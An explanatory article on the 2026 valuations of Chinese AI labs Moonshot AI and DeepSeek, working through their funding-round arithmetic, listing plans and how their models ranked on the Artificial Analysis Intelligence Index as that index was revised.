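# Valuations of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek compared with their models' benchmark standing in October 2026

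## The two labs and what the October 2026 coverage compared

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese companies that develop large language models. Both are private, so no stock exchange sets a price for their shares. In the first week of October 2026, the press reported that investors had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion. DeepSeek had passed that figure in the summer and was raising money again. Some of the coverage compared Moonshot's valuation with the performance of its newest model, which came close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on several public tests.

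The comparison is interesting because the valuations are so far apart. In June, The Next Web (2026) valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion and Anthropic at around $965 billion. If a company worth roughly a twentieth as much sells a model nearly as good, then either investors are paying for something other than test results or one of the numbers is wrong. The October reports gave readers little evidence for deciding between these explanations.

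### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), the company's Chinese name comes from Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, Yang's favourite album. Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the venture firm HSG (formerly Sequoia China) have backed Moonshot.

Kimi is the name of both Moonshot's chatbot and the models behind it. The chatbot was popular in China in 2024, but Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, estimates that its monthly users fell from more than 20 million to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025, while DeepSeek gained users. Moonshot at first did not release its models. According to The Wire China (2025), it began to do so after DeepSeek became famous with models that anyone could download.

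Moonshot won back attention in July 2025 with its K2 model, partly because it was cheap to use and partly because it suited "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task on its own. K2 had one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K2.5 followed in January 2026, and the K2.6 series had replaced it by June. Companies in Silicon Valley have used these models. In March, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on K2.5, and the delivery company DoorDash has been sending what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi.

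K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and was still Moonshot's leading model when October began. On launch day, Fortune (2026) gave its size as 2.7 trillion parameters. A week later, Gordon (2026), writing about the two labs' plans to list on a stock exchange, gave it as 2.8 trillion. At either size, it was the largest model any developer had offered for download. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), well below the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5 but high compared with almost every other Chinese model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put the price at roughly $12 per million tokens, near that of Anthropic's mid-tier models and well above Moonshot's earlier discounted prices.

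The company earns its money from chatbot subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. According to Sacra, Moonshot began earning more abroad than in China in February 2026, and over seven in ten of the people who signed up after K3's launch were in other countries.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou and financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The lab closed its first external funding round only in June 2026, according to Sacra. That round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, with no earlier outside valuation for comparison, whereas Moonshot had raised a series of funding rounds, each at a new valuation.

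According to The Next Web, the two labs also have different priorities, with Moonshot focusing on consumer products and revenue and DeepSeek on research and giving its models away. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, when its cheaply trained models unsettled stock markets and pushed Moonshot to release its own models openly.

DeepSeek's V4 family dates from April 2026. The Decoder described the top version, V4-Pro, as the largest open-weight model up to that time, and K3 surpassed it in size three months later. V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and can run on Huawei processors, so it does not depend on American chips. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, about a seventeenth of K3's price.

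DeepSeek was selling the V4 family when K3 appeared, and Axios reported that day that an update was expected soon. By the autumn, DeepSeek had released something newer. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) lists DeepSeek among the Chinese developers that together released 16 models in September. Comparing DeepSeek's October fundraising with V4 therefore probably means using a model that the lab had already begun to replace or extend.

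### What the numbers measure

A valuation is the worth of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for part of it. In its June round, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of a little over 350 billion yuan ($52 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took the valuation from a regulatory filing by a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly. That is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation is about 300 billion yuan. The new investors bought 50/350 of the company, or about one seventh, and the valuation applies the price they paid to the other six sevenths.

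If a report doesn't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, the uncertainty could be as large as the whole sum raised. For a round of this size, that is several billion dollars, more than the $2 billion gap between Moonshot's $50 billion valuation and DeepSeek's $52 billion.

Private valuations also move in jumps, because they change only when a new funding round is negotiated. A listed company's share price can react to a rival's model within a day. Shares of Z.ai, a Chinese AI company already listed in Hong Kong, fell by almost 30% the day after Moonshot announced K3, though chip stocks were already falling, so traders had more than K3 to react to.

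Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is current subscription and usage revenue projected over a year. The Next Web reported that Moonshot's ARR passed $200 million in April 2026, about double its level at the start of March. That is equivalent to about $17 million a month from customers. When a business doubles in weeks, its ARR is far higher than the revenue in its annual accounts, and the projection also depends on customers staying. Analysts divide a valuation by ARR to get a revenue multiple, which is the usual way to compare the prices of companies of different sizes.

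A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or science exam questions, used to score and compare AI models. The score is the share of tasks a model gets right, or a figure derived from that share. Who ran the test matters, because developers choose which benchmarks to publish when they launch a model. Moonshot's K3 was consistently among the top three on the benchmarks the company released with it. Arena.AI, an independent tester, ranked K3 first, ahead of Anthropic. Axios cautioned on launch day that people had been using K3 for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it would do real work. These benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a model has or what they will pay, both of which matter to investors.

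A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date, so a model can lose that status as newer ones are released. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder supported the case for Moonshot by noting that K2.6 reportedly matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks. By mid-July, Moonshot was comparing K3 with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All the American models used for comparison had changed within a few months, and a lab that hadn't improved its models in that time would have fallen behind the frontier even with the same scores.

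An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, others can download and run under a licence. Journalists often call such models "open-source", although the developer may keep the training data and methods private. Moonshot first launched K3 as a paid service and promised the weights for 27 July, so for eleven days outsiders could use the model but not inspect it, modify it or run it themselves.

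Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, which makes it harder to judge either company's value from the quality of its model. Other firms, including American ones, can run the weights on their own machines and sell access. One industry executive explained to Gordon that these firms pay for chips and electricity but not for developing the model. A high benchmark score may therefore attract many users who never pay the lab that built the model. This applies much less to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are available only as a service.

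### The October reports

The $50 billion valuation of Moonshot was two months old when it made headlines in October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) had reported on 5 August that Moonshot was opening a funding round at that valuation, the last round before an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares on an exchange. The October coverage added that the round had reportedly closed at that valuation.

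Euronews published its article on 6 October. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) put the two labs in one story, with Moonshot aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027 and DeepSeek raising between 80 and 100 billion yuan in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The DeepSeek figure is easy to misread. At the exchange rates of the time it comes to something like $12 billion to $15 billion, and it is the amount of money DeepSeek wanted to bring in. It cannot stand beside Moonshot's $50 billion, which is the worth of the whole company. (Tencent, incidentally, is an investor in both labs, so it had no need to choose between them.)

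A day later, Kitson (2026) made the link to benchmarks explicit. In *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion*, published on the Irish site TechCentral, he wrote that K3 had shown in "several key benchmarks" that it could rival Anthropic and OpenAI, and he presented the coming IPO as a consequence of that success. He named no benchmark and gave no score. He put Moonshot's valuation at around $50 billion, up from $31.5 billion in a round completed earlier in the summer, and said the company might hope to raise as much as $5 billion by listing. He gave no valuation for DeepSeek and did not assess its models. He mentioned it only because Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data security investigations involving both labs, which left Moonshot's timetable and final valuation uncertain.

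Kitson's sentence most likely goes back to the July launch, when Moonshot said that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own claims were stronger and more specific than "can rival", and a reader could check them. By October the claim no longer named the other models. The line under Kitson's headline attributes it to the company, but the body of the article states it as fact.

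Later in the month, coverage shifted to stock market listings. On 19 October, the Thai news site Post Today (2026) reported on Chinese AI start-ups raising money ahead of planned listings. It repeated the $50 billion figure and compared Moonshot's and DeepSeek's fundraising with Anthropic's and OpenAI's preparations to go public.

In October, DeepSeek also raised $15.9 billion at a new valuation of $90 billion, according to Sacra, which cites Crunchbase, a database of company funding. DeepSeek was therefore worth more than Moonshot in October 2026 on either its June or its October valuation, but by very different margins. The June valuation was about 4% higher than Moonshot's, a negligible difference for estimates of this sort, while the October valuation was nearly twice Moonshot's.

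The dates of the main events show how the early October coverage sits between two Moonshot models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 0 |
| 6 October | Euronews reports Moonshot at $50 billion and DeepSeek raising 80–100 billion yuan | 82 |
| 7 October | Kitson reports Moonshot at about $50 billion and K3 as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | 83 |
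| 23 October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99 |

Kitson was judging Moonshot by K3, a model almost three months old, and the company released a newer one sixteen days later. Three months is a long time in AI, and Chinese developers alone had released 16 models in September. A claim that K3 could rival the Americans "now" would have needed a comparison with the models they were selling in October.

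The pairing still has some merit. Moonshot opened its round at $50 billion less than three weeks after K3 came out, so investors had K3 to judge by when they first considered that price. The July results are therefore the right ones for understanding what those investors thought they were buying. They are a poor guide to Moonshot's standing when the articles appeared, and they don't help explain DeepSeek's $90 billion valuation, which dates from October, when the lab's last widely discussed model was from April.

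## Establishing what each lab was worth

A press report of a valuation may describe a finished deal or a price still under negotiation, and it may count the new investors' money or leave it out. Five questions sort out most cases, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Had the round closed, or were the company and its investors still talking?
2. Is the figure pre-money or post-money?
3. Who reported it, and who told them?
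4. In which currency did the investors pay?
5. On what date did the price apply?

At 10:37 on 6 October, 东方财富网's *月之暗面据悉即将完成IPO前融资 估值将达500亿美元* (2026), a one-sentence brief on a Chinese financial portal, described Moonshot's funding round as about to close. At 11:07, 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026) reported that it had closed.

Many of the October reports rely on Bloomberg, so counting headlines would overstate the evidence. 凤凰网 credited the agency, the Emirati newspaper البيان carried its text in Arabic in *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), and 金融界 cited it three days later in *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). Bloomberg cited unnamed people, and Moonshot did not comment. The valuation has some separate support, because TechNode based its August report of a round at $50 billion on the Chinese outlet 21 Finance, which had its own source.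 The evidence that the round closed comes mainly from Bloomberg.

DeepSeek's figures also rest on anonymous sources, but official records allow some checks on them.

### The arithmetic

Two formulas connect the numbers in any funding round:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

stake sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) put DeepSeek's valuation in its June round at more than $50 billion. If $50 billion is the pre-money figure, the post-money valuation is $57.4 billion and the investors bought about 13% of the company (7.4/57.4). If $50 billion is the post-money figure, they bought about 15% (7.4/50). The filing that Caixin found supports the post-money reading.

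DeepSeek's investors paid in yuan, so every dollar figure for the company depends on an exchange rate. In June 50 billion yuan was worth about $7.4 billion, or 6.76 yuan to the dollar. At that rate 500 billion yuan is $74 billion, but rounding the rate to 7 gives $71 billion. Some outlets, including Euronews, write yuan amounts with ¥, which is also the sign for Japanese yen.

Translation causes bigger errors. Chinese speakers count large sums in units of 亿, or 100 million, which has no single-word equivalent in English. 500亿 is therefore 50 billion, but someone who reads 亿 as "billion" gets 500 billion, which is ten times too much. This is an easy mistake to make when a site reposts Chinese news in English. It would give Moonshot a valuation of $500 billion, more than half of Anthropic's, and most readers would notice.

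Readers might not notice if 亿 (100 million) is mistranslated as "billion" in DeepSeek's figures. The company initially aimed to raise 500亿 yuan, or 50 billion, in its autumn round, and investors in that round seem to have valued the whole company at around 500 billion. The mistranslated target would therefore match the valuation and look familiar. Calculating the stake reveals the error, because investing 500 billion yuan in a company already worth 500 billion would have bought half of DeepSeek.

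### Moonshot's rising price

金融界 gives the most complete history of Moonshot's funding. The last column below shows the result of the stake formula for its figures, assuming each valuation is post-money.

| Date | Money raised | Reported valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | over $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | over 67% |
| February 2024 | over $1 billion | $2.5 billion | over 40% |
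| December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 12% |
| February 2026 | over $0.7 billion | $10 billion | over 7% |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| July 2026 | over $3.5 billion | $35 billion | over 10% |
| October 2026 | undisclosed | about $50 billion | unknown |

The top row looks wrong, because it implies that the first investors bought two thirds of a two-month-old company, and founders rarely sell that much. Perhaps $300 million was the pre-money valuation, or the $200 million covers more than one deal. The 2024 stake is also large, but Alibaba led that round and may well have wanted a big holding. From December 2025 on, the stakes are typical for a fast-growing company.

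The valuation rose almost twelvefold between December and October. Huang Lichong, an investment executive quoted by 金融界, said money had come in faster than investors can normally check whether a valuation holds up. He saw both real improvement in the business and a rush to buy before the listing.

Reports of Moonshot's valuation in July differ. On 22 July, Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, cited a single source who said the round had closed at a valuation of $30 billion. The same day, Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a round at $31.5 billion would close in the coming days. By October, Chinese accounts put the valuation at $35 billion.

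According to 金融界, Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion, raised more than $3.5 billion and closed the round early. The $31.5 billion and $35 billion valuations differ by $3.5 billion, so they most likely describe the same round before and after the new money, with investors getting about a tenth of the company. 东方财富网's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026) supports this by calling the $31.5 billion a pre-money valuation.

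That article, however, assigns the $31.5 billion to a round in June and the $35 billion to another in July. If the July investors put in $3.5 billion and the company was worth $35 billion afterwards, it was worth $31.5 billion just before. Any money raised in a separate June round starting from $31.5 billion would have pushed the valuation above that, so both rounds are possible only if the price then fell. A single round that Moonshot priced in June and closed in July would fit better. Jiang's $30 billion may be a rounded figure.

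If investors agreed on the $31.5 billion valuation in June, before K3 came out, the model's published benchmark results cannot explain that price, although some investors may have seen it early. Demand after the launch could still have affected how much Moonshot raised, and the round ended up far larger than planned.

It is less clear whether the October figure of $50 billion includes the new money. In early September, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) called it a pre-money valuation. A month later, the Bloomberg text in البيان said the closed round had lifted the valuation to about $50 billion, which sounds more like a post-money figure. But the same text values the company at $31.5 billion in the earlier summer round, which excludes the money raised in that round. If Bloomberg was consistent, the $50 billion is also pre-money, which seems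 more likely.

Moonshot's post-money valuation would then be higher by the amount it raised. If the round were as large as July's, the valuation would be $53.5 billion, slightly above DeepSeek's June valuation of $52 billion. Which lab had the higher valuation in early October could therefore depend on the size of the round, which Moonshot has not disclosed.

The choice between pre-money and post-money valuations also affects how fast Moonshot's price seems to have risen. From $31.5 billion to $50 billion is a rise of 59%, but $3.5 billion of the increase is cash that the July investors paid in. Dividing the new pre-money valuation by the previous post-money valuation shows how much more investors would pay for the same company. For Moonshot this is 50/35, a rise of 43%.

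### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek's June round raised about 51 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion himself, Tencent about 10 billion and CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and several investment firms also took part. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state vehicle, put in about 0.98 billion.

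*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported the closing on 16 June. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) gives the terms, citing the technology publication The Information. Commercial investors such as Tencent, JD.com and CATL got no votes and accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell their holdings. The state fund invested in the company directly, with votes and without a lock-up.

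These terms mean the June figure of $52 billion may understate what DeepSeek was worth. Most of the outside money in this round bought non-voting shares that buyers cannot sell until mid-2031, and investors would normally ask for a lower price in return. If, for illustration, the restrictions make a share worth a fifth less, the 350 billion yuan valuation would correspond to about 437 billion yuan, or roughly $65 billion, at the price of ordinary shares.

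The figure could also be off in the other direction. Liang, who already controlled the company, put in about 39% of the new money, so his payment is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would offer. Outsiders put in about 31 billion yuan for about 9% of DeepSeek. They cannot sell for five years, so no resale will test the price soon. If the state fund paid the same price per share as Tencent, Tencent accepted a worse share for the same money, perhaps because it wanted a connection with DeepSeek as much as a financial return.

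Moonshot's latest investors, by contrast, bought into what the company expected to be its last private round, with a listing perhaps months away. They and the investors in DeepSeek's June round were therefore paying for rather different things, even before accounting for differences between the models.

### DeepSeek's autumn round

DeepSeek began raising money again almost at once, starting a new round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. On 23 July Gordon reported that DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of up to $71 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraising target rose to about 100 billion yuan and finally to about 105.5 billion because so many investors wanted to take part.

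DeepSeek's funding round was still open when Euronews reported on 6 October that the company was raising 80 to 100 billion yuan. The only price outside investors had paid by then was the one set in June. At the end of October, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, and the company registry recorded the change in ownership on 17 November. Yicai Global converts the valuation to $91.7 billion and calls it post-money. Sacra's $90 billion figure evidently refers to the same round.

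DeepSeek has confirmed neither the amount nor the valuation, but the registry makes a partial check possible. A Chinese company's registered capital is a nominal sum, far smaller than what investors pay, and its growth reveals how large a share the newcomers received. 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4475 million yuan to 19.9187 million. The increase of 3.4712 million is 17.4% of the new total. (The partnership through which the 31 named investors hold their stake has 17.265%. Someone else may have bought the small remainder directly.)

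If the buyers of that 17.4% paid 105.5 billion yuan, all at the same price, the post-money valuation was about 605 billion yuan (105.5/0.174), within 2% of the reported 615.5 billion. The pre-money valuation was then about 500 billion.

Tencent's share gives a second estimate of the partnership's total investment. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, cites a report that Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, and 钛媒体 gives its share of the partnership as 9.57%. These figures imply a total of 104.5 billion yuan, close to the total in the press. The registry cannot prove how much cash changed hands, but the recorded stakes fit the amounts in the press well.

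A pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan is about $71 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, which matches Gordon's summer figure. If his figure was also pre-money, DeepSeek may have kept the same share price from July to October and sold more shares. Almost all of the apparent increase from $71 billion to about $90 billion would then be cash from the new investment.

According to 郑, the investors in this round also have no votes and hold their stakes through the partnership. CATL's group doubled its contribution to 10 billion yuan, while Tencent paid the same as in June. China Mobile and a unit of the brokerage CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money, according to Yicai Global, and Meituan also joined. Tencent, China Mobile and Meituan had all previously invested in Moonshot.

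### The two prices on the same basis

The table compares each lab's latest funding round with its previous one. It treats Moonshot's $50 billion valuation as pre-money and uses the registry calculation for DeepSeek.

| | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Previous post-money valuation | $35 billion (July) | about 350 billion yuan, $52 billion (June) |
| New pre-money valuation | about $50 billion | about 500 billion yuan, $74 billion |
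| Rise between them | 43% | 43% |
| New money | undisclosed | about 105.5 billion yuan, $15.7 billion |
| New post-money valuation | above $50 billion | 605 to 616 billion yuan, $90 to $92 billion |

Before the new investment, DeepSeek's valuation was about one and a half times Moonshot's. Dividing DeepSeek's $90 billion by Moonshot's $50 billion gives a ratio of nearly two, but this probably compares a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, with a pre-money one. If Moonshot's $50 billion also includes the new investment, the higher ratio is correct.

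Both prices rose by 43%, but the match is partly chance. Negotiators like round numbers, and the periods differ, since DeepSeek's rise starts in June and Moonshot's in July. Still, if K3's results had set Moonshot well apart from the rest of the Chinese industry, its price should have risen faster than DeepSeek's, and on these figures it didn't. Investors may have been raising their valuations of leading Chinese labs in general.

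### Plans to list

If Moonshot raises the full $5 billion in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, at a valuation of $50 billion before the new money, it will sell about 9% of the company. 金融界 names Bank of America as overall coordinator, and China International Capital Corporation, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors, the banks that vouch for the application. Moonshot planned to start gauging investors' interest in October.

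Moonshot has already made some of the legal changes that a listing requires. In July Dina reported that the company was dismantling its "red-chip" structure, in which an offshore company owns the Chinese business. On 29 July, according to 金融界, Moonshot became a joint-stock company, with Yang Zhilin as chairman.

Moonshot's listing timetable has slipped a little. In July Dina thought the listing could come as soon as 2026. In August TechNode's source denied that Moonshot would file that month, and in early September the company declined to comment on reports that it had filed confidentially. A week later Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, reported that Moonshot was also considering Shanghai, because it needed cash and Hong Kong had a long queue. 金融界 counts 879 applications before the Hong Kong exchange in the first nine months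 of 2026, including those left over from 2025, and 118 completed listings.

Moonshot also needs permission from China's securities regulator. According to Gordon, the regulator treats a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one and may hesitate to approve companies in strategic technologies. The data security investigations could add to the delay.

DeepSeek has chosen to list on Shanghai's STAR market, a board for technology companies. In July Gordon said the listing would come in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. He noted that companies seen as national champions tend to list on the mainland first, where they can reach domestic savers but fewer foreign funds. According to a source whom 郑 cites, DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities by November to prepare the listing. The brokerage is also a shareholder through its unit. 东方财富网's November article expects the application in 2027, which DeepSeek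 has not confirmed. A listing that year would give DeepSeek a daily market price, but the commercial investors who bought in June would still be locked up for about four years.

For Moonshot, wallstreetONLINE's *50 Milliarden* (2026) still reported the $50 billion valuation and the planned IPO on 13 November. The prospectus should show whether that valuation is pre-money or post-money, since Hong Kong's rules require a company to disclose what its last private investors paid.

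## Reading the labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index

Kitson named no benchmark when he wrote that K3 could rival the American models. In October, journalists who cited a score often took it from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks. Kimi K3 entered the index in July with 57 points, in third place. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests before K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, entered in October with 55 points, in fourth place. On the same tests, K3.1 Pro scores 11 points more than K3.

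### How Artificial Analysis computes the score

The index is a weighted average of scores on nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total. The table shows the tests and weights that Artificial Analysis has used since 27 October 2026.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
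| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs carried out by typing commands | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows, also by typing commands | 70 | 3 | 15% |
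| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions on reasoning and knowledge | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and runs the tests itself, so a lab cannot choose which results to show, as Moonshot could when it launched K3. Other organisations wrote several of the tests, including FrontierCode (from the software company Cognition) and AutomationBench (from Zapier).

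On most tests, the score is the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt. AA-Briefcase is scored differently because an office project has no single right answer. Judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria and compare it with other models' work. The results become an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a higher number means more expected wins. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a figure between 0 and 1.

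The judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three companies that also have models in the ranking. Moonshot has no model on the panel. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to limit any preference for models from the same family. K3.1 Pro still had a higher rating on this test than Google's best model at the end of October, so there is no obvious sign of bias against it.

A score also depends on how long a model may work before it answers. Labs sell the same model at several "effort" settings, and headline rankings normally use the highest. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much to run.

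### The July and October rankings

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on 17 July, the day after its release, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 44 points, the same as Kimi K2.6, the model K3 replaced.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, ranks fourth of 215 comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It is three points behind the leader, Opus 5.5, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models it had overtaken, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Meta's Muse Wonder and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017.

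| Date in 2026 | Index version | Leading American models | Best Kimi model | Best DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5: 60; Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 | K2.6: 54 | V4-Pro: 52 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | K3: 57 | V4-Pro: 44 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: 53 | K3.1 Pro: 55 | V4.1 Flash 1017: below 55 |
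| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57; GPT-6.1 Sol: 55 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | V4.1 Flash 1017: 32 |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in the row for 23 October date from 30 September, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared the two.

DeepSeek did more between April and October than the coverage of its fundraising suggested. It updated V4-Pro in August, and Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model releases, reported that the new version scored one point more than a model with 52. That put DeepSeek at 53, up from 44 a month earlier. Part of the rise came from a small revision of the index, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also rose from 51 in July to 53, but most of it must have come from improvements to DeepSeek's model.

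DeepSeek was well behind Moonshot on the index, by 13 points in July and 14 on 27 October. Investors nevertheless valued DeepSeek more highly.

박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, placed both labs near the top of Artificial Analysis' rankings, but on different indexes. Moonshot ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek ranked second on a cybersecurity index.

### Why K3.1 Pro has a lower score than K3

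Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index when the best models solve nearly all the questions or when labs could have trained on them. The index had been on version 4.1 since June. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. Version 4.3 followed three days later with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Artificial Analysis retested the models it already listed, and by early October its *Kimi K3 (Max)* showed K3 scoring 44, down from 57.

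Moonshot had not made K3 any worse. The scores to compare are K3's 44 points and K3.1 Pro's 55, both on version 4.3 of the index.

The table breaks down K3's score of 44 by test. It uses the version 4.3 weights and the test scores in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, except for the two AA-Omniscience figures, which are from July.

| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | K3's result | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
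| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo 1496, or 49.8% | 7.47 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work tasks) | 10% | Elo 1543, or 52.2% | 5.22 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 58.3% | 2.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 12.6% | 1.26 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | 59.5% | 5.95 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5% | 88.7% | 4.44 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 46% | 4.60 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 49% | 2.45 |
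| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 46.9% | 4.69 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 22.0% | 2.20 |
| CritPt | 10% | 23.4% | 2.34 |
| Total | 100% | | 43.5 |

More than half of the 13-point fall comes from Terminal-Bench. K3 solved 85.0% of the tasks in the old edition, 2.1, but 12.6% in edition 4.0. Both editions had a 10% weight in September, so the change lowered K3's index score by 7.2 points.

K3.1 Pro solves 67% of the same Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, the best result of any model when version 5 came out. It solves about 36 more of the 66 tasks than K3 does, which adds 5.4 points to its index score. This one test therefore accounts for about half of the 11-point difference between the two Kimi models.

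K3.1 Pro is a "post-trained" version of K3, according to Franzen, which means that Moonshot trained the existing model further instead of building a new one. Such training can greatly improve particular skills. The Terminal-Bench tasks are public, so Moonshot may have trained the model on similar work, and the jump may overstate its progress at programming in general. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. Opus 5.5 scored 46%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 28%. However, FrontierCode also differs in what it measures, which is whether a program's maintainers would accept the change, so the gap between K3.1 Pro's two results doesn't prove that Moonshot trained for Terminal-Bench.

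Moonshot's scores had already fallen this way once. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave that model 54 points in April, but three months later the same model had 44. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a public gallery of model designs, therefore stores the scores from each version of the index separately.

Revisions to the index lower some models' scores more than others, so they can also change the ranking. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 59 points on 2 September, two more than K3 had received in July. By the end of September it had 41, three fewer than K3.

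### The revision of 27 October

K3.1 Pro had been fourth for four days when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 53 to 57, although neither model had changed. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. At least six models now ranked above K3.1 Pro, and its distance from the leader had grown from 3 points to 12.

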